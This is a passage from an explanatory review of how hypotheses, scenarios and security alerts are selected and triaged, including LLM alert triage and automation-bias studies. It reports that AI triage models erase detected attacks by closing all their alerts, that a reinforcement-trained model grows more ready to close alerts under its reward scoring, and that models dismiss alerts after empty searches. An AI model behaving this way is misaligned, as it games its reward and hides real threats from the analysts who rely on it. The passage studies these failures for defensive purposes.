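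Eker and Kwakkel use a version with two steps. They first keep only the simulated futures in which every outcome falls in the worse half of its range. Then they compare every possible set of the required size and choose the one with the highest diversity:

diversity = (1 − *w*) × smallest distance + *w* × average distance

The distances are between the outcomes of each pair of scenarios in the set, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The smallest distance is included to keep out duplicates. For example, four scenarios with losses of 0, 0, 9 and 9 have an average distance of 6, while losses of 0, 3, 6 and 9 have an average of 5. Ranking by the average alone would therefore select the set with two pairs of duplicates. The smallest distances are 0 and 3, so with *w* = 0.5 the first set scores 3 and the evenly spread set scores 4.

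The 63% guarantee doesn't apply to this measure, because adding a scenario that closely resembles another lowers the total. Comparing every set also becomes slow on long lists, since 500 scenarios form about 2.6 billion sets of four.

Eker and Kwakkel tested their approach on a standard made-up problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. Plans designed for the selected scenarios were more robust and offered a wider range of trade-offs than plans designed for a single reference scenario. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of using several scenarios.

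Scenarios that experts write by hand can also be less varied than they could be. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg found this was true of the storylines behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's emissions scenarios.

### The Futures Wheel experiment

These methods can only choose from what a generator has produced. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) examines how varied the output of AI agents is. It uses the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming exercise in which participants list the immediate consequences of a new technology, then the consequences of those consequences, and so on.

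The experiment covered four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers. Six agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, each had a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". They worked separately through three rounds and, in the last, they proposed systemic consequences, which spread widely through society. The agents then sorted their consequences into risks, benefits and unclear cases, and another model removed duplicate risks. The researchers ran this process 30 times for each of the four uses.

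An average run produced between 86 consequences (for the toy) and 110 (for the griefbot). Setting aside benefits and unclear cases left 32 and 58 risks respectively, and removing duplicates left 27 and 47. The first step therefore accounted for most of the reduction, while the second removed fewer than a fifth of the risks. Some repetition remained, since at least three of the 21 risks listed for the chatbot describe the burden of worsening mental health on health services.

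For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople did the exercise individually, some with AI help.

| Source | Distinct risks per technology |
|---|---|
| AI agents, average run | 27–47 |
| Experts without AI | 7–17 |
| Laypeople without AI | 14–20 |
| Experts with AI | 23–32 |
| Laypeople with AI | 13–23 |

With AI help, the experts produced about as many risks as the agents, but the types of risk differed. At least 84% of the agents' risks for each technology counted as systemic, compared with as few as 24% of the risks that people produced with AI help. The agents' instructions defined a systemic consequence, which may explain part of this difference.

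Another 290 experts rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged the humans' risks to be more likely and more severe than the agents', but less novel. This comparison is imperfect because 170 experts rated the agents' risks and 120 rated the humans', and one group may have been stricter.

Running the agents more often did not fill the gaps in their lists. The number of distinct risks and benefits levelled off after about 20 runs. Most of the risks were social or legal, and none were environmental. Two other models also produced almost no environmental consequences. Seven senior specialists reviewed the lists for three of the technologies and found them broad, but added 19 risks, including electronic waste from discarded toys and the possibility that a child might tell the toy about abuse without any adult ever finding out.

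### What variety can cost

The most serious objection to variety is that it can displace likelier dangers. Many selectors subtract a penalty for similarity from each score, for example:

adjusted score = *λ* × score − (1 − *λ*) × similarity to the closest hypothesis already chosen

Suppose a likely danger has a score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8, while a far-fetched one has a score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1. With *λ* = 0.5, the far-fetched danger ranks higher, at 0.10 to 0.05. With *λ* = 0.7, the likely one ranks higher, at 0.39 to 0.18. The choice therefore depends on a weight that someone has to set. *ViCoR* (2026), a method for selecting medical training data, limits this problem by applying its penalty only to a shortlist of high scorers. Valuing scenarios by the weak points they expose also helps, because a scenario then gets no credit just for being strange.

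Variety is the wrong aim for some lists. For example, two similar flaws in separate programs each need their own repair, so an ordinary ranking works better than a method that treats the second flaw as a repeat.

The result also depends on how the selector measures similarity. Comparing the texts would put a storm and a cyberattack far apart, while comparing the damage would put them closer together, because both can leave the hospital without backup power. An earthquake and a blockade might both halt chip production for a month, but diplomacy could prevent only the blockade. Comparing outcomes therefore suits a team testing whether its plans would cope, and comparing causes suits one looking for ways to prevent the harm. A team that needs both can select with each measure in turn, and keep a few places for randomly drawn hypotheses in case both methods leave something out.

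Merging near-duplicates can also remove important detail. In the Futures Wheel experiment, the model that removed duplicates started with one agent's risks and added another agent's only if they weren't already on the list. A vague early version could therefore block a specific later one. For example, the agents warned of "regulatory fragmentation", while people described one country regulating AI toys as consumer products and another applying child-safeguarding rules. If a model discarded the people's description as a duplicate, reviewers would lose the detail they need to know which laws to check. It is safer to group similar hypotheses without deleting any, show reviewers the most specific one in each group, and let them open the rest.

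## Alert triage in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. It chooses among thousands of alerts a day, and many of its decisions take only minutes. Researchers can evaluate its alert selection unusually well, because they can plant attacks in recorded or simulated data and count how many reach an analyst.

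### From detector to decision

Software detectors raise the alerts, often by applying detection rules, which are queries run against every new record in a log. One public rule raises an alert when someone uses the Windows program certutil to encode a file, because a thief might do this to disguise stolen data. Administrators sometimes encode files this way for ordinary reasons, which also triggers the alert.

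A first-tier analyst then claims the alert and gathers evidence. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes this work at a university centre where researchers served as first-tier analysts. If the alert is about a connection to a suspicious address, the analyst looks up the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, and works out who owns that machine. The analyst writes up the evidence and either closes the alert or escalates it. Second-tier analysts, who have more access to internal systems, investigate escalated alerts and decide how to respond. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), describes a third tier that hunts for hidden intruders and examines compromised machines.

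Discarded alerts include those that analysts closed and those that nobody had time to open. Tuning also prevents some alerts from being raised. When a rule raises too many false alarms, someone adds an exclusion, which stops it from firing in a particular circumstance. For example, one rule warned whenever an important scheduled task was deleted, and upgrades to Microsoft Defender kept setting it off, so a maintainer made the rule ignore deletions by machine accounts.

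Individual exclusions may be sensible, but people rarely revisit them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when they applied to the collection's only rule for an attack technique. An excluded event leaves no alert, so even a perfect audit of closed alerts would miss it.

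Better rules can reduce the need for exclusions. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause significantly more work if they don't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that match general signs of malice, which are meant to catch more attacks, also cause more work.

### How many alerts go unread

Surveys consistently show that security teams leave a large share of alerts uninvestigated, but vendors fund many of these surveys. TechSpective describes a 2026 survey by the Ponemon Institute, commissioned by Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams. The average organisation reported 4,330 alerts a day and seven staff to handle them, who investigated 37%. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), published by the training organisation SANS, gives similar figures of more than 3,000 alerts a day, with nearly half uninvestigated in many organisations.

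The Ponemon averages are hard to take literally. If all seven people did nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have about two minutes for each alert they investigated. At ten minutes per alert, they could investigate only 8% of all alerts received. Many of the reported investigations must therefore be very brief or largely automated.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts from a working centre instead of using a survey. The alerts covered four years, with 24,000 to 134,000 arriving each day. About 0.01% were linked to true attacks, a base rate 20 times lower than in the earlier example of 10,000 hypotheses. The centre knew of 11 successful attacks in that period, so each one set off about a thousand alerts on average. An analyst can therefore miss many alerts about an attack and still catch it, so it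 is important to count missed attacks as well as missed alerts.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is the best-known account of the problem from the analysts' side. The analysts interviewed described false-positive rates approaching 99%, but they used the term for both false alarms and benign triggers. In a false alarm, no security-related event has happened. In a benign trigger, the rule has correctly detected what it was written to detect, such as an outdated version of Java, but the organisation has decided to accept it, perhaps because an old system needs it.

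These interviews predate the current generation of AI tools, but the distinction still matters. In the centre that Yang and colleagues studied, 49% of alerts were correct matches with an innocent business explanation, and another 27% were failed attacks. Most alerts were therefore true in some sense, as were the 36 of 45 reports to curl that described ordinary bugs. A better detector can remove false alarms, but recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation.

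### Joining weak signals

A single event is often too ambiguous to justify an analyst's time. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic are each common, but together on one machine in one day they may mean that an intruder has broken in and is copying data. Risk-based alerting, a method popular with users of the log-analysis product Splunk, adds up such signals for each machine or user.

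In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested risk-based alerting on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test networks. Their method ranked an alert higher if its rule was severe or rarely fired, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert occurred close together, or if the alerts did not follow a regular schedule. On average, a true alert outranked a false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% when alerts were ranked by severity alone.

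That is a large improvement, but a true alert may still be far down the list. If one true alert is ranked among 10,000 false ones and placed above 92% of them, 800 false alerts are ahead of it. Recall within budget measures the share of attacks that analysts would reach.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured this directly in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The company has 200 people, 343 devices and 35 kinds of log, which record about 415,000 events a day. Canale planted 26 types of attack and added innocent activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs. Canale allowed ten false alarms a day.

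The method that Canale recommends first reduces the weight of signals from rules that fire often. If a signal has a score *s* and its rule fires *f* times a day:

weight = *s* / (1 + *f*/10)

A signal with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 0.6 if its rule fires five times a day, but only 0.01 if it fires 800 times. Each new signal then raises the risk score of the person, machine or program it concerns:

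new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − weight)

This risk halves every six hours if nothing else happens, and an alert requires a risk of at least 0.7. The method also passes 40% of each signal's weight to directly linked people and machines.

Suppose an employee's account has a signal with a weight of 0.5, and a laptop and a computing job linked to the account each have one with a weight of 0.6. None of the three reaches the alert threshold of 0.7 on its own. But the links make the laptop and the job each count as a further signal about the account, with a weight of 0.24. This raises the account's risk to 1 − 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.76 = 0.71, which is enough for an alert. The method ignores links through anything with more than 150 connections, because a widely used server would otherwise spread suspicion to all its users.

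| Method | False alarms a day at its own settings | Attacks found at those settings | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, one event at a time | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Rules with exclusions and counts | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Signals joined for each person or machine | 11 | 63% | 63% |
| Signals also joined across links | 19 | 71% | 71% |

The simple rules find the most attacks, but these are hard to pick out among thousands of false alarms. To isolate the effect of the links, Canale kept the signals the same but stopped spreading risk along the links. Recall within budget fell from 81% to 62% for attacks that left traces in several layers of the company's systems, but only from 66% to 63% for attacks confined to one layer, because there was little to link.

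Linking signals gives analysts more case files to open, because one attack raises alerts on everything it touches. They open about four files for each attack detected, compared with about two when the method ignores links. Linking also requires accurate records of who owns which devices and accounts. Without the list of devices, the method treated a person's laptop and account as unrelated, and false alarms rose by 64%.

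### Why a larger fleet halves recall

When Canale multiplied the company's people and traffic by ten, recall at a limit of ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32% for one of the tuned methods. Detection cost less than $0.0003 per million events at either size, so computing power was not the obstacle. An attack leaves about as many traces in a large company as in a small one, but there are ten times as many innocent events that could rank above it. A limit of ten false alarms a day in a company ten times as large is therefore roughly as strict as a limit of one a day in the original.

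A company that hired analysts in proportion to its alert volume would presumably lose less recall. If the team stays the same size, the ranking has to become much more accurate just to maintain the same recall.

### What a language model closes

Canale next gave the alerts to a language model, with up to 25 of the events behind each alert and some background on the people and machines involved. If the model judged an alert benign with at least 70% confidence, the system closed it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 each cut false alarms by about 90%.

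| Selector | Attacks reaching analysts | False alarms a day | Detected attacks erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined signals, no model | 53% | 32.7 | – |
| With Flash-Lite | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| With Flash-Lite and a stricter closing rule | 38% | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |
| With Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

An attack counts as erased when the model closes every alert about it. A centre could find erased attacks only by checking the closed alerts. If it checked only the alerts still in its queue, the model would appear very successful, because the share of those alerts that were real rose from 57% to 88%.

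Much of the difficulty is that attacks and innocent work leave similar traces. Invented evidence doesn't explain the losses, since the models cited only events they were given. Background information helped. When the records linking people to machines were removed, the share of attacks that Flash-Lite passed to analysts fell from 30% to 21%. The rule for closing alerts was also lax, because it allowed even a perfectly calibrated model to close alerts that had a 30% chance of being attacks. These models were far from that well calibrated, and the stated confidence of one scored no better than answering 50% every time.

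Training can make a model too ready to close alerts. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If *p* is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 40%. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had not seen. In six training runs, that rate rose to between 43% and 86%. Canale thinks the scoring is a likely explanation but could not test this directly.

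### Limiting the model in advance

The stricter closing rule in the table lets the model close an alert only if the model is at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. Alone, this rule recovered only about a third of the attacks that Flash-Lite had erased. Canale therefore built a complete system in which a fixed policy acts before the model. The policy sends rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts. The model receives only the rest, still under the stricter rule.

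Over three simulated periods, the detectors found 127 of 209 attacks (61%), with 17.8 false alarms a day. The policy sent 102 of the 127 to analysts regardless of Gemini 4's output. Gemini 4 then reduced false alarms to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 attacks. It closed 109 alerts that showed parts of attacks, but every detected attack had at least one other alert that stayed open.

That perfect record did not hold on three new simulated periods, in which analysts received 57% of attacks and the model erased four. Still, most of the improvement came from better detection. In one period, with the same number of false alarms, 37% of attacks got past Gemini 4 when its alerts were not joined across links, compared with 67% when they were.

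The policy could not help with unfamiliar attacks. Canale had written ten of the 26 attack types after tuning the rules. The complete system found only 14 of the 81 attacks of these ten types (17%), compared with 113 of the 128 attacks of the other types (88%). Most of this gap arose before the model received any input, because the rules produced few alerts for attacks that nobody had in mind during tuning.

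Results on real data are mixed. Canale's methods found the planted intruders within budget only once when tested on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Those records came from a single source and so offered few links. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals at a company with over 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks in their data with two false alarms, but they could count only the attacks the company already knew about. Canale's simulation has an unrealistically high rate of attacks, with dozens a day on 200 people. At realistic rates, nearly all of an analyst's cases would be false alarms.

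### When a search finds nothing

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how AI models investigate alerts. They used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, taken from a four-day recording of the network under attack. A model received one alert at a time, chose how to search the surrounding logs, and then dismissed or escalated the alert.

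They tested five common ways of organising the model's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest ran up to three searches and gave an answer. Another used each result to guide the next search, and a third ran that process three times and took a majority vote. The remaining two had the model review its own answer, one by criticising it and the other by generating questions to check it.

Every method missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%. The simplest method did best, although the others used more computing. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, so a newer model might miss fewer, but the losses with Gemini 4 in Canale's simulation suggest that the problem persists.

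Many misses followed searches that found nothing. The method that searched step by step dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty search may only mean that the model looked for the wrong name or in the wrong hour.

In the published counts, finding no records did not help distinguish attacks from harmless alerts. The five methods together made 1,125 investigations of attack alerts and 5,110 of harmless ones. They found no records and dismissed the alert in 211 investigations of attacks (19%) and 937 investigations of harmless alerts (18%). Because most alerts are harmless, 82% of these dismissals were correct, which makes the practice look safe.

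Asking the model to reconsider made its decisions less accurate overall. The self-criticism method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while the checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In most of the reversals under self-criticism, the model retrieved no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had.

### Why dismissal needs stronger evidence

A dismissed alert may never get the second look that an escalated alert gets. Suppose a second-tier review costs $100 and reliably catches an attack that would otherwise cost $100,000. The review breaks even at a 0.1% chance of an attack, so the centre should be at least 99.9% sure that the alert is harmless before dismissing it. Busy reviewers might have found other attacks in the same time, but even counting that loss, a review would have to cost $30,000, or 300 times as much, to justify dismissing alerts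 at 70% confidence.

Four of the five methods, however, found less evidence on average before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Tsegai and colleagues therefore designed a system, AIDA, that escalates an alert only if it finds concrete evidence of an attack, and dismisses one only if it finds positive evidence of an innocent explanation or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closing the case. If neither requirement is met, AIDA searches again, for up to three rounds.

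AIDA divides the work between AI agents. An investigator gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. A challenger, which sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides or orders more searching. In one case, a user had logged in to her email seven times in three minutes, and the investigator was 95% confident that this was an attack. The challenger pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that email programs often reconnect. The judge correctly dismissed the alert.

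On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the other methods escalated 8.5–14.0%. Nearly all of the extra escalations were attack alerts, since 18% of the alerts came from the attack. AIDA made about twice as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert, or roughly $470 a day for a centre with 4,330 daily alerts.

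A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, shows what each agent contributed. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Agents | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

Working alone, the investigator missed no more attack alerts than all three agents did together. In the main test, the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time to dismiss a harmless alert. The large fall in misses therefore seems to come mainly from how the investigator searches, including its instruction to treat an empty search result as inconclusive. The challenger and judge mostly prevent false alarms.

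The 3.1% also depends on the kind of attack. Two noisy kinds of website scanning produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and AIDA missed four of the other five. It also escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. If only 0.01% of alerts were real attacks, the base rate Yang and colleagues measured, the same error rate would give analysts about 120 harmless alerts for every real one. AIDA performed nearly as well with one small open model as with GPT-4.1, but with another it caught only 9% of attack alerts.

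A simpler way to favour escalation is to run several investigations and escalate the alert if any of them justifies it. Between them, the five original methods caught 88% of the attack alerts, compared with 60% for the best one alone. CORTEX, a system from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for a security vendor, applies this rule to alerts from working centres. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent, but Wei and colleagues give no separate figure for missed attacks.

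### Analyst time with AI help

Few studies test these tools on analysts at work. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, did so at a university centre, where two researchers spent 14 months as analysts and built an AI assistant. It gathers evidence and drafts a report, and the analyst decides what to do. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 live alerts, and three of them closed enough to compare:

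| Analyst | Alerts closed | Median time with AI | Own estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | about 15 minutes, up to an hour if novel |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

The researchers estimate a time saving of 30–50%, which is plausible for A2 and A3 but uncertain for A5. The analysts reported the times without AI from memory and chose which alerts to give the assistant. However, the measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look slower than it was.

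In a small pilot by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, two researchers handled eight alerts twice each, once with AI and once without, and reported a time saving of about 40%. The second attempt at an alert was easier because they already knew the answer. On first attempts alone, alerts took an average of 15.9 minutes without AI and 10.0 with it, a saving of 37%. But this comparison includes only four alerts in each condition, and the researchers had built the tool themselves.

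Neither study checked whether the decisions were right. In the field study, analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text for 91% of alerts but kept its verdict for only 67%. They made the verdict more serious twice and less serious 34 times, often with good reason in the latter cases. For example, the assistant gave uncertain verdicts on 15 similar alerts, which analysts closed as harmless because they knew that students often set up this kind of connection. Agreement with the assistant is also weak evidence that it was right, because automation bias can lead analysts to accept wrong verdicts. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, 2025) did measure accuracy. In a laboratory test on standard data, 13 non-experts classified alerts 21% more accurately and 24% faster with AI help.

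A saving of this size helps, but it does not ensure that a team can investigate every alert. If a team investigates 37% of its alerts and AI halves the time each one takes, it can investigate 74%. If the number of alerts then doubled, the share would fall back to 37%.

### Risks without quick feedback

The methods above that depend on known answers are the hardest to transfer to risk hypotheses, which take longer to check. Canale needed labelled attacks to tune the rules, and Tsegai and colleagues needed them to calculate that AIDA missed 3.1%. An analyst can find out within the hour whether a strange login was a colleague's by asking them, but nobody can settle so quickly whether a blockade would halt chip production. Unprecedented risks also resemble unfamiliar attacks more than familiar ones, and Canale's system found 17% of the unfamiliar attacks.

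The lesson about empty searches applies even when nobody knows which scenarios are realistic. Suppose a scenario has a 10% chance of being realistic, and an AI model finds no sign of it in shipping records. If a realistic scenario would leave a sign in those records only 30% of the time, and an unrealistic one never would, the empty search should lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%. A selector can record what it searched and how likely the search was to find a sign if the scenario were realistic, so that a reviewer can tell a thorough search from a superficial one.

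Combining weak signals is riskier outside security logs, because the formula treats each signal as independent. If one language model writes ten versions of the same scenario, each with a weight of 0.3, their combined risk reaches 97% even though they all come from one source. Signals about the same supplier or AI model are worth combining only if they come from different evidence.

A fixed policy can also exempt some scenarios from a model's judgement, for instance by sending a person every scenario with more than a set number of deaths. But a generator can easily produce more of these scenarios than people can read. The policy then has to rank them, just as the flaws in CISA's most urgent class need ranking.

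The rule about dismissal needs the most adaptation. An analyst can often prove that an alert is harmless by finding the backup job that caused it. Positive evidence that a future catastrophe will not happen rarely exists, so applying the rule strictly would keep nearly every scenario open and overwhelm the reviewers. A team could instead set a scenario aside with a review date and a condition for reopening it, such as an insurer withdrawing cover for ships in the strait. The exclusions at SigmaHQ had neither, which helps explain why so many remained after the problem that prompted them was gone.

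## How people judge what a machine shows them

Ranking the right hypothesis first does not help if the reviewer misjudges it. Reviewers go wrong in four ways that people often confuse. They make commission errors when they follow wrong advice from a machine, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both are forms of automation bias. The cry-wolf effect, or alarm fatigue, is the tendency to ignore a source that has raised many false alarms. The rare-target effect is the tendency to miss things because they seldom appear, even when no machine is giving advice.

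The differences matter because a remedy for one effect can make another worse. For example, warning reviewers that a list contains errors can help those who trust it too much, but it can also deepen the distrust of those who have already stopped reading it.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Several studies in the 1990s identified both kinds of error. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared people doing the same task with and without a machine's help. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students completed eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to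 do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct readings were on the same screen.

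The aided group still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7 for the unaided group. It got about 11 more right on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would have stopped improving the total once it was wrong on about one event in five.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. But those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds.

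Skitka also asked whether people overlook contrary evidence or see it but trust the computer more. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other is failing. They also read how reliable each source was, and they generally followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to check. But later experiments suggest that some people check too little, some discount what they find, and some look at the contrary reading without taking it in.

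In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that commission and omission errors both result from how people allocate their attention. People with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever a machine seems to be handling, so they examine the underlying information less often or less carefully. This would explain why both errors are most common under heavy workloads and why experts make them too.

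Reviewers of risk hypotheses have a harder time avoiding omission errors than Skitka's students did. A student could catch an unannounced event by glancing at a gauge, but a reviewer usually can't see the discarded hypotheses.

### Too many false alarms

Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity, because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most of these alarms turn out to be false, which can lead operators to lose trust in them and respond more slowly or not at all.

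Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, measured the cry-wolf effect in 138 students, who worked on a demanding computer task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the session, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none. The journal version, *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), treats this as evidence that the cry-wolf effect is real.

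Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true, responding to a random quarter of all alarms misses 75% of the emergencies. When missing an emergency is much worse than responding to a false alarm, it is better to respond every time. In the earlier example of 518 hypotheses with a precision of 3.7%, a reviewer who matched probabilities would open about 19 at random and find, on average, 0.7 of the 19 real dangers.

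People who can also observe the situation themselves may do much better. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts from actual air traffic control warning that aircraft were on conflicting paths, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers also watch the aircraft for themselves, so an alert is rarely their only evidence, and they had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

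Driving research is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports an experiment in which participants ignored warning sounds whether the sounds were mostly right or mostly wrong. The paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms were beneficial, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Distrust can therefore protect people from omission errors, but it also leads them to ignore some true warnings.

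### Things that rarely appear

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

Specialists also miss more cases at work when those cases are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

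People who rarely find anything seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a find and to stop searching sooner. Haste explains some of their misses, since searchers in one laboratory study caught mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

Good selection should weaken the rare-target effect because it makes real hypotheses less rare. In the running example, the filter raises the share of real hypotheses from 0.2% to 3.7%, and with a perfect ranking, 38% of the first 50 would be real. However, one kind of danger can stay rare even when the list contains many real hypotheses. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer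 who sees dozens of real software flaws a week could overlook the one report of deliberate sabotage. The comparison is loose, since these experiments used pictures and a written claim takes longer to judge.

### Doctors with faulty AI advice

Medicine has the best recent experiments on automation bias, because researchers can write a case with a known answer and then add errors to the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

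Doctors given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none.

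Experience offers some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
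|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern among trainees, with more advanced residents much less prone to automation bias, but it included only 20 of them.

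Studies closer to normal practice are more reassuring. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE and judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. They usually caught these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model's help. But the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

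*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received the assessments from notes by doctors who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

Ignoring good advice is also a common mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well alone. People sometimes follow AI when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, so a selector's users need help avoiding both mistakes.

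### Persuasion where nobody can check the answer

Many risk hypotheses, unlike diagnoses, have no right answer that anyone can look up. A better comparison for these is the field experiment in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, in which Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied how people choose which innovations deserve a closer look. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 entries that MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises, had received for a global health competition. They decided whether each entry met the minimum standard for the next round.

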